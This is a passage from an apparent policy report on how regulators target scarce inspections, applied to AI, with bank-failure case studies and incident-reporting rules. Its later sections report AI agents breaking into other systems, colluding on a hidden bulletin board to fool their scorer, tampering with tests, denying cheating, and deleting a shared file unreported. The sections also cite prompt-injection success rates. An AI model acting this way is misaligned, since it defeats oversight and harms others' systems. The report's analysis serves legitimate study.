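| Faulty systems found | 9 | 2 |

Hiring tools account for 100 of the 900 faulty systems (11%), but for nine of the eleven that inspectors found (82%). The regulator's annual report could therefore present the inspection results as proof that its scores work. The regulator's files also list 4,989 systems with no recorded fault, but inspectors have looked at only 89 of them.

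A careful official would divide faults by inspections and get 10% for hiring tools and 20% for homework apps. But two faults in ten inspections is weak evidence that homework apps are worse. If their true rate were also 10%, ten inspections would still turn up two or more faults about a quarter of the time.

She could also estimate the total. Inspectors visited one homework app in 400, so multiplying the number of faults they found by 400 gives the correct figure of 800. This works only if the ten apps were typical. If inspectors visited them because of complaints, the estimate would probably be too high. If the regulator then cancelled the ten visits because they had found so little, it could no longer make the estimate. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections often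 fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

A regulator that keeps visiting both groups can recover. If it divided each year's inspections in proportion to the faults found the year before, homework apps would on average get 18% of the visits in the second year, 31% in the third and 47% in the fourth. It cannot recover if it never visits one group, which is why reformers recommend a few random inspections. Minimal-risk systems under the AI Act are in roughly the same position as a group that gets no visits.

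De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling some of the gaps with expert judgement where experts consistently agree. If every experienced inspector thinks spam filters are harmless, a regulator could record them as harmless without visiting any. That seems reasonable for spam filters, but the method fails when all the experts make the same mistake.

### Model myopia

Officials become attached to the risk indicators that seemed right when their agency designed its framework, so they miss new risks that the framework does not include. Black and Baldwin call this "model myopia." Officials who follow the framework are also less likely to be blamed than those who depart from it. Some agencies promoted risk-based regulation to their own staff as protection from criticism.

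A regulator can miss a build-up of risk even if it compares risk scores from one year to the next. If its average score falls from 60 to 50, the risks it measures may have shrunk while others grew, or officials may have scored more generously. Baldwin and Black (2016) point out in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that a risk nobody recognises does not reach the agenda. Their example is the links between banks, which the economics of the time led supervisors to overlook before the financial crisis.

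AI rules may already have a similar blind spot. The EU's list of high-risk uses dates largely from a 2021 draft and does not include companion chatbots, which are the subject of several lawsuits over children's deaths.

Some regulators back-test their risk assessments, returning to them a year or so later to see whether they were right. Black and Baldwin report that one regulator's supervisors routinely overestimated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%. The regulator then adjusted the weight it gave to those assessments.

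An error of that size matters because good controls lower a firm's score. Suppose a firm has an inherent risk of 80 points, and its supervisor believes that its controls remove 65% of the risk, leaving 28 points. If the supervisor has overrated the controls by 30%, they remove only 50% and leave 40 points, which is 43% more risk than the supervisor thinks. Black and Baldwin do not name the regulator, so it is hard to say how common such an error is. Back-testing covers only firms that supervisors have assessed, so it can correct a regulator's view of those firms but not of the others.

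### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, grew quickly by borrowing on the financial markets instead of relying mainly on savers' deposits. The markets stopped lending to it in August 2007, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* describes this as the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

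The Financial Services Authority (FSA) classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm but did not supervise it as one. In early 2006 the bank's supervisors proposed a full review every two years, but their managers chose one every three years, according to Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008). The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) describes this as the lightest regime available.

Between full reviews, supervisors were supposed to keep up with a firm through regular meetings. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that they held eight with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. None took place in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007, five of them on the same day. Moore compares this with an average of 43 meetings at the five largest retail banks. Until June 2006, Northern Rock's supervisors came from a department that mainly dealt with insurance companies.

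According to a summary that the FSA's internal auditors published in March 2008, the panels that assessed firms' risks did not have to see any developed financial analysis, so they could easily miss how much Northern Rock's funding differed from that of other banks. As the bank became riskier in 2006 and 2007, its supervisors entered none of the new risks in the FSA's database, where senior staff might have noticed them. The bank's rapid lending growth did not lead the FSA to reassess its risk, according to Clayton (2015), in *Failures in the prudential regulation of banks in the UK and US*.

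The light regime probably made the FSA less likely to reconsider it. The FSA held so few meetings with the bank that its files contained little that would have made a manager question the three-year interval, although anybody could have seen the bank's growth in its published accounts.

The auditors blamed many problems besides triage. They supported the FSA's risk-based framework but criticised how staff had applied it, according to the press release in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. They found too few people assigned to the bank, weak oversight by managers and poor use of information that the FSA already had. They considered Northern Rock an extreme case, not typical of how the FSA treated high-impact firms. Pollock reports that the department for large banks had lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew, and that several big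 takeovers were occupying senior officials.

The Treasury Committee held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible for the bank's difficulties, but it also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". The FSA's board thought that even acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. That view is convenient for the regulator but plausible, because no supervisor could have reopened the markets on which the bank depended.

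### Silicon Valley Bank

American supervisors had much more information about Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sorts most of the banks it supervises by size. In 2018 it raised the threshold for the group it supervises more strictly from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. It concluded in its 2023 review that this change delayed stricter supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

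The bank's assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Supervisors spent fewer hours on it each year from 2017 to 2020, partly because the pandemic interrupted examinations. The hours rose only after the bank moved to the stricter group in February 2021, when its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20. Staff called this jump a "cliff effect". They had not prepared for the change earlier, partly because senior officials did not want them to impose large-bank rules on a bank not yet in that group.

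Until the move, supervisors judged Silicon Valley Bank by measures meant for smaller banks. One compared a bank's core deposits with its total assets, on the theory that core deposits tend to stay put. The bank looked stable by this measure. But much of its money came from technology companies with large uninsured accounts, and many of those companies shared investors. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and state officials closed the bank the next day.

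The old rating also stayed in place after the bank changed category. In July 2021 supervisors had again rated the bank's parent company satisfactory in every respect. In November the new team identified six problems with how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, but staff questioned whether they could change a rating that was only four months old. The first downgrade came in August 2022.

Supervisors knew a good deal about Silicon Valley Bank's problems but acted slowly, so ignorance explains less of what went wrong there than at Northern Rock. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the review's executive summary describes its basic problems as "widespread and well-known".

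The review puts the bank's own directors and managers first among the causes, because they pursued short-term profit and removed the bank's protection against rising interest rates. It also blames supervisors who kept waiting for more evidence, and a policy of reducing burdens on banks, which made staff reluctant to press their concerns. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concede that tougher rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure". The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) emphasises the bank's business model, fast growth and weak controls. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the Federal Reserve blames the looser rules of 2018 and passes over inflation and its own interest rate rises.

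Both banks at least had supervisors and a file, but a minimal-risk AI product has neither, so officials would have to learn about a growing problem from someone else.

### Who has to report an AI incident

A regulator can learn from incident reports about places its inspectors never visit. British employers must report certain injuries at work. Black and Baldwin note that slips and trips are so common that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, can work out which industries and circumstances produce them.

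The AI Act also requires incident reports, but from fewer organisations. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers a narrower set of events. For example, developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if the theft results in death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe.

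| Type of system | Report due under the AI Act | Report due under California's law |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable general-purpose models | To the AI Office, without undue delay | To the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, if training took more than 10^26 operations |
| Other general-purpose models | None | None |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring tools | To the national authority, usually within 15 days, once the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | None |
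| Listed systems that their providers have exempted | None | None |
| Chatbots and other limited-risk systems | None, unless the incident involves a model in the first row | None, unless the incident involves a model in the first row |
| Minimal-risk systems | None | None |

Other laws require reports of some of the same events, such as data leaks and faults in medical devices. California's law also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, whereas the AI Act's duties for models may not apply until a model is released. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

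California's definition of catastrophe covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so it excludes harm that builds up slowly. A thousand injuries in separate conversations would not qualify, even if the same fault caused them all.

Regulators can lack information even about the companies that must report. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused.

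A provider must also recognise that an incident has happened. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to report as soon as it finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. If a hiring tool illegally discriminated against 1,000 applicants, that would probably be a serious incident. But the provider might see only the scores, and employers would see the job performance only of the people they hired, so none of them would have an obvious reason to report anything.

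### Databases built from the news

Volunteers and international bodies try to fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone and relies mostly on press reports for evidence. Its editors have recorded more than 1,000 incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles.

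These collections help officials learn what kinds of things go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often. Newspapers report a robotaxi crash more readily than a mistaken insurance quote, and the collections can more easily miss incidents that only local newspapers cover or that nobody reports in English. An entry may concern one person or a million. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or more journalists may be writing about it.

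A news database also doesn't show how many systems ran without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Official registers don't yet provide that count either, since Dutch public bodies had entered only 5% of their systems in theirs. A news database has the same defect as a regulator's own inspection records, except that editors rather than inspectors decide which cases get attention.

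### When outsiders find the harm first

Regulators do not have to find every problem themselves. Parents discovered the alleged harm at Character.AI, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its own systems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, although the update had done well in most of the company's tests.

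Journalists can investigate systems that ordinary users cannot. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the risk scores that software had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county. They checked who had been charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who had not been charged, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The software's maker disputed the analysis in public, and other researchers could test both sides' claims.

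If outsiders reliably find serious harm, regulators can wait for them and save their inspectors' time. This works best when one person suffers a great deal and knows that an AI system was involved, but even then it can be slow. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt demands to hundreds of thousands of people, who knew where the letters came from. It still ran for about four years before the government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

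Outsiders are much less likely to notice harm that is spread thinly. Suppose a sleep app has a million users, 5,000 of whom would develop serious insomnia in a year anyway, and its bad advice causes another 100 cases. The number of cases would normally vary by about 70 from year to year, so even a complete count might not reveal the extra ones. Neither the 100 people nor their doctors would have any particular reason to blame the app.

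Higher petrol prices in Germany were a real harm of this type, and economists published the evidence about three years after pricing software became widely available there. They probably could not have done so without the price reports that stations were required to file.

The victims of other harms never learn that they were harmed. American hospitals and insurers used software to choose patients for extra medical care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that the software predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients whom the software passed over were not told, so they did not know they had anything to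 complain about.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a large hospital's patient records, including those of patients the software had not picked. The economists had prices from stations with and without the software. Outsiders rarely get such complete data on a minimal-risk product. Its maker has no duty under the AI Act to collect this data, and a researcher who suspects a problem usually has to ask the company for whatever it has kept.

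## Is the worst risk still in the most capable models?

Many AI safety researchers believe that only a handful of AI models could cause a catastrophe, and they want regulators to concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. If they are right, the shortage of data on sleep apps and pricing software matters less, and it is sensible to leave the low-risk tier alone, because inspectors could better use their time on a few large companies.

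### The case for watching a few developers

A spam filter cannot help anyone design a pathogen, however many people use it, but a highly capable model might. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, starts from this kind of difference. They think ordinary product rules suit frontier models badly because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to stop customers from misusing a released model, and others can soon copy or steal what one company has built. They want developers to report to the government and assess a model's dangers before release. In terms of the expected-harm formula, they are claiming that severity can be high enough to outweigh any difference in the number of users.

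There are also few frontier developers, so supervising them takes few resources. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) regulating the company rather than each model, for instance once its yearly spending on AI research passes $1 billion. A company could then not avoid regulation by distilling a smaller model or keeping its best one in-house. California's law already partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

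Events in 2026 strengthened the case. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, and President Trump rejected the idea. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments treat his rivals, but a slowdown would constrain his own company too.

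The break-in at Hugging Face was also larger than the first reports suggested, and the agents' reported actions were all beyond the abilities of a sleep app. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that OpenAI agents under test had used an old wiki to communicate and had attacked a software repository, where they tried to upload malicious code.

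### How much a model examination covers

Examining a few models would also cover much of the low-risk tier if everyday products run on them. Suppose that 8,000 of the 20,000 systems in the imaginary country use models from ten developers, and that a thorough examination of one developer's models takes 500 working days. Examining all ten developers' models would take 5,000 days, while inspecting the 8,000 products at 20 days each would take 160,000, or 32 times as long. Examining the models would be the better use of time even if it prevented only 4% as much harm as inspecting every product. The AI Office could also do the work once for all 27 member states.

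These figures are invented, but the ratio is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot. The argument is strong, and it applies to any fault that a model passes on to every product built on it, such as a tendency to encourage a suicidal user.

It does not apply to faults that arise later. A travel agency can give a sound model the wrong refund policy, or connect it to a customer database it has no reason to see. The same Claude models that wrote safe sepsis software when working alone wrote dangerous software when working in teams. Hacker and colleagues cite some scholars who worry that the AI Act's duties on models create an appearance of control.

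Other systems do not use a frontier model. Many of the risky ones in New South Wales, for example, only follow written rules.

### How long the leaders keep a capability to themselves

Supervising a few companies works only while no one else has the dangerous capability. Open-weight models limit that time, because anyone can download their weights and run them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best of them, most of which are Chinese, were still some months behind.

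Three months is short compared with the time enforcement takes. More than four months after the break-in at Hugging Face came to light, the AI Office had not opened a formal case. If the lag stayed at three months, a model of similar ability could be free to download before the Office had finished its first case about the original.

The AI Act's extra duties also apply to open-weight models above its compute threshold, so their developers are in the examined group too. But an official who finds a serious fault in a downloaded model cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, which they cannot do with a model they reach only through a company's servers.

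Safeguards on closed models are also imperfect. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives a 2.9% chance that one attempt to get help with biological weapons will bypass the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who made 25 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But success in this test means that the model gave a forbidden answer, which is far from a working weapon, and a company can ban an account after the third suspicious request.

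The three-month figure is an average over standard tests, and an open-weight model that matches the leading model of three months earlier on exam questions may be further behind on a task that takes days. Running thousands of agents also costs far more than downloading one model. Even a short lead is useful if officials use it well, because tests of the leading models show hospitals and software companies what attackers will probably be able to do a few months later.

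### What the cheating tests measure

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
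|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could change if Gray Swan repeated the test. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

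The scores measure how often agents cheat, not how much damage they do. In one run, an agent told to free disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. That run counts the same as one in which an agent edits its own test results. Suppose a strong model cheats in 0.8% of runs, and each cheat costs €1,000 on average because the model can reach valuable systems. A weak model cheats in 62.8% of runs, at €10 each. Cheating by the strong model then costs an average of €8 per run, compared with €6.28 for the weak one, although the weak one cheats nearly 80 times as often.

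Small cheats may still predict large ones. Faisal reports that, in research Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Cawley (2026) makes the same point in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A direct test would compare each model's score with the harm its agents later cause in real use, but the tracker is too new for that.

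Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) ran a comparable test on hacking exercises and counted any banned shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, differences that chance could explain. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. When staff asked the models about it afterwards, most did not admit to it. A regulator who relies on agents' reports on their own work would therefore miss many of these cases.

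The institute concluded that training methods "substantially" shape cheating and that a model's raw capability is only part of the explanation, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This supports supervising developers, since they choose the training methods, but it is a weaker argument for examining only the most capable models. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of cheaper, faster models, so an office that looked only at each company's best model might never test it, while one that supervised Google as a company could.

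Results for open-weight models support examining less capable systems. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that open-weight models did much worse than closed ones in a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers who could try 15 different attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%. A small firm that wants a cheap agent for its invoices may well choose an open-weight model, and nobody inspects the resulting agent.

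### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs its own system of triage. They expect AI to change society at the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies, because organisations take years to adopt new tools. They think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things worse. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to absorb attacks and accidents, whichever model causes them.

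If criminals use AI to write convincing phishing emails, a bank that delays suspicious payments protects its customers whichever model the criminals used, even one that no regulator has heard of. A follow-up published in May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading brittle, because they depend on a single chokepoint. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the most capable models, which is good evidence for this.

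Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, quotes three further objections to extraordinary measures from the essay: they restrict people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal policymaking process. The essay concedes that resilience requires far more people to act than controls on a few companies do.

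This view implies that officials should triage by activity, not by whether the software is AI. A labour inspectorate would check hiring, a financial regulator would check lending, and each would ask whether the outcome broke its existing rules. American agencies did this for years before ChatGPT in areas including employment, credit, housing and public benefits, according to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025). The New South Wales study fits this approach, since the researchers could infer almost nothing about a system's risk from the fact that it met the definition of AI.

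Narayanan and Kapoor's policy is more demanding than leaving AI to the market, because they want existing institutions to become considerably stronger. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe a libertarian alternative, associated with the writer Adam Thierer, in which the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but do little else. With Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in November that advanced AI is a transformative technology and that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is one of many defences worth having (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). That is closer to the frontier position than the phrase "normal technology" suggests, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about which defence most needs money.

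But sector law has the same shortage of inspectors as AI law, and it doesn't cover new products that belong to no sector. Companion chatbots were one such product until American states passed laws for them.

### Sorting the known cases

Evidence on where harm has come from would help settle the argument. The incident databases could supply a large sample, but a newspaper report about a faulty hiring tool, for example, seldom names the underlying model. The table shows eight of the best-documented cases, classified by hand under the AI Act's categories, including cases outside the EU.

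| Case | Year of main disclosure | Likely status under the AI Act | Frontier developer's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida risk scores for people arrested | 2016 | High-risk | No |
| Robodebt demands in Australia | 2019 | Probably not AI | No |
| Software that picked patients for extra care | 2019 | Probably high-risk | No |
| Petrol pricing in Germany | 2020 | Minimal-risk | No |
| Character.AI and teenagers | 2024 | Limited-risk | Unclear |
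| ChatGPT's flattering update | 2025 | Limited-risk product, model with extra duties | Yes |
| Grok's sexual images | 2026 | Limited-risk product, since covered by a ban | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 2026 | Disputed, because the models were in testing | Yes |

Eight famous cases cannot show what share of harm comes from each group, and they leave out any cases that nobody noticed. The four cases without a frontier model all came to light by 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and the three clear frontier cases are all from the last two years. This pattern fits the claim that danger is moving towards the most capable models, but it also fits the simpler explanation that journalists now focus mostly on a few famous companies.

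The case for concentrating on frontier developers best fits the break-in, which required rare abilities and which only the developer could have prevented at its source. The ordinary-technology view better fits the first three rows. In each, an institution with power over people trusted a bad measure, and a court, a welfare ombudsman or a health regulator had the authority to question it without knowing anything about neural networks.

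Neither position explains the petrol prices well, because the software was unremarkable and competition law usually looks for an agreement between firms, which the stations did not need. Each position partly explains the chatbot cases, because a developer can correct the underlying model, while the company that sells the product decides whether children may use it late at night.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

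Supporters of frontier regulation could accept all this and reply that overpriced petrol is not a catastrophe. Discussions of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, usually imagine one decisive event caused by a superintelligent system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) challenges this view by adding an accumulative kind, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after an event it could earlier have survived. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor.

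A decisive risk has a single source, and its harm spreads through almost every part of society at once. In an accumulative risk, many AI systems each damage one area, such as the economy or public trust, and the damage in one area makes the others worse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. By then AI has flooded public debate with fakes, made mass surveillance available to every government and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source cannot agree on what has happened, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

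The story is a thought experiment that shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also relies on an attack that probably only a very capable system could carry out, so a supporter of frontier regulation could argue that stopping that attack would have prevented the collapse. The best answer is that a society this fragile would also have been vulnerable to other shocks, such as a pandemic or a solar storm.

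Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody can track so many small effects, and answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She acknowledges that researchers still have to identify the warning signs of a dangerous threshold.

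The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* why this kind of risk is hard to regulate. A serious accident can persuade politicians to act against a decisive risk. But a slowly weakening system may absorb every shock until it reaches a tipping point, so there may be no such accident beforehand. Banks ran down their reserves for decades before 2008, and while they could still borrow from one another, nothing forced regulators to respond.

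Vredenburgh also argues that caution fails when officials take one decision at a time. Suppose a government refuses any AI product that adds more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and 500 products each add 0.01%. Every product would pass, but together they would add nearly 5%. She points out that the problem affects frontier models too, since each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last.

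Her article responds to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had analysed how humanity might survive powerful AI. They reply that their approach already covers slow catastrophes because it extends thousands of years ahead. They also think that a government that applied the precautionary principle properly would notice the problem. It would take into account that this year's products make next year's harder to refuse, and the total risk would eventually cross its limit. They concede that real governments may not behave this way, and that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China carried on.

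Their reply is right about an ideal government, but it requires someone to add up the total, and no AI regulator has that job. Cappelen and colleagues add that an accumulative risk can end in extinction, because AI systems could gather power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. The patchwork of weaker agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe could develop that way.

Kasirzadeh wants governments to prepare for both kinds of risk. She proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans. She also proposes a network of sector regulators that share data on how smaller harms combine. She does not say how to divide a limited staff between the two.

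## What can a regulator do with the staff it has?

A regulator with limited staff can choose which firms to visit by comparing how much harm each visit would prevent. In Black and Baldwin's earlier example, spending £5,000 on Millco removes 60 units of risk, while spending the same amount on Scatterco, which has the higher score, removes only 20. If there were ten firms of each kind and the regulator had £50,000, starting with the highest scores would use the whole budget on the Scattercos and remove 200 units of risk, whereas visiting the Millcos would remove 600.

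Black and Baldwin would keep the estimate of how a firm will respond, which they call "amenability analysis", separate from the risk score. If resistance raised a firm's risk score, inspectors would go first to the firms where they achieve least, and if it lowered the score, firms would gain by resisting. With two separate numbers, officials have to choose openly between the largest risks and the reductions that take the least effort. Scatterco is still the more dangerous firm, so they can't ignore it indefinitely.

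A company that sells one hiring tool to 500 employers is probably like Millco, because one correction reaches every customer. If 500 employers each built their own CV-sorter on a free model, they would be more like Scatterco.

### What better targeting could achieve

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, offers unusually good evidence on how to target inspections. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. For one programme, OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average, and often drew lots to decide which to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a study of 13,251 workplaces that entered this lottery between 2001 and 2010. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

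OSHA chose workplaces for inspection at random, so the chosen and unchosen groups should have been alike in other respects. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Their preplanned analysis gave a weaker result of 0.8 fewer injuries (4%) over about four years. If inspections did nothing, a difference that large would still appear about 7% of the time. The preplanned analysis probably understates the effect, because it does not adjust for the 24% of unchosen workplaces that OSHA inspected within three years anyway. Either way, OSHA spent little per serious injury prevented, about $1,400 using the higher estimate of injuries prevented and $4,250 using the lower.

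The researchers then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA would have achieved by visiting other workplaces. Inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as the actual inspections did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The article values the gain at up to $850 million over the decade, and *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) puts it at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers.

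That second result is encouraging for a regulator that cannot predict how firms will respond, because a good forecast of harm captured most of the benefit in these workplaces. The two rankings can still disagree, as they do in the invented example of Millco and Scatterco. OSHA fell short because it relied on past injury rates, which can be a poor guide to present danger.

AI regulators could not copy the method yet. OSHA had injury figures from thousands of employers, but reports of serious incidents from high-risk AI systems do not start until December 2027. The lottery also covered only workplaces with bad records, so it does not show what visits to workplaces that seem safe would achieve.

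### A framework for low-risk firms

In their 2012 work on low risks, Black and Baldwin developed a method with the four environmental regulators of the UK and Ireland. They distinguish risks that are inherently low from those that are low only because somebody manages a real danger well. They also separate stable risks from those that may change or accumulate, such as when thousands of farms each wash a little effluent into the same river. Officials then consider whether the firms are willing and able to comply. The table gives the suggested intensity of regulation, where "high" means high for a low-risk firm.

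| Type of firm | Inherently low, stable | Low through good management, stable | Inherently low, may change or accumulate | Low through good management, may change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Willing but less able | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Less willing but able | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Less willing and less able | Medium | Medium | High | High |

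Officials tried the method on septic tanks, of which Ireland alone has more than 300,000. Most owners are households that seldom think about their tank and know little about maintaining it, and leaks from many tanks can together pollute groundwater. The officials therefore put septic tanks in the bottom right-hand cell. Routine visits were impractical, so they favoured testing the water downstream and looking for faulty tanks only where it was dirty. They added a few random visits, self-certification by owners, information campaigns and work with manufacturers on better designs.

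An AI regulator could do something similar to the downstream test by posing as a user. For example, an official could ask 50 popular wellness apps the same 200 questions about medicines and self-harm. If 30 of them give the same dangerous answer, they probably share a model, and one call to its supplier may be enough to get all 30 fixed. The test takes little staff time because a program can ask the questions. It would miss harm that builds up over months of conversation, and an app that detected the test could behave better than usual.

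Officials liked the framework in interviews and workshops, but Black and Baldwin did not measure whether it reduced pollution. Classifying each firm would take time that low-risk firms by definition do not merit, so Black and Baldwin suggest classifying whole sectors, which will be wrong for some firms. Politics can also override the classification. Baldwin and Black note that Ireland's environmental regulator at first categorised septic tanks on operational grounds, but concerns about political accountability prevailed in 2012–13.

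Regulators can reach low-risk firms without visiting them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which at one point inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years, used a fatal tractor accident in the BBC radio serial *The Archers* to warn farmers. It also tried inspections limited to chosen themes, which let a small staff compare many firms on one danger, but some inspectors felt unable to act on other dangers they saw.

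### Random checks of the low-risk tier

Philip Hampton's review, *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005), made risk-based inspection official policy in Britain. Hampton wanted no inspections without a reason, but he also recommended that every risk assessment "include a small element of random inspection". Random visits test whether the risk scores are right, which targeted visits cannot do. They also mean that a firm tempted to break the law always faces some chance of a visit.

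A small random sample is informative but cannot prove that a group is safe. If a regulator checks 100 systems drawn at random from 10,000 and finds nothing wrong, it can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 300 of the 10,000 are harmful. If 300 were harmful, each check would have a 97% chance of picking a sound system, and all 100 checks would do so 4.8% of the time (0.97^100).

| Random checks that all find nothing | Highest plausible share of harmful systems | Number out of 10,000 |
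|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |

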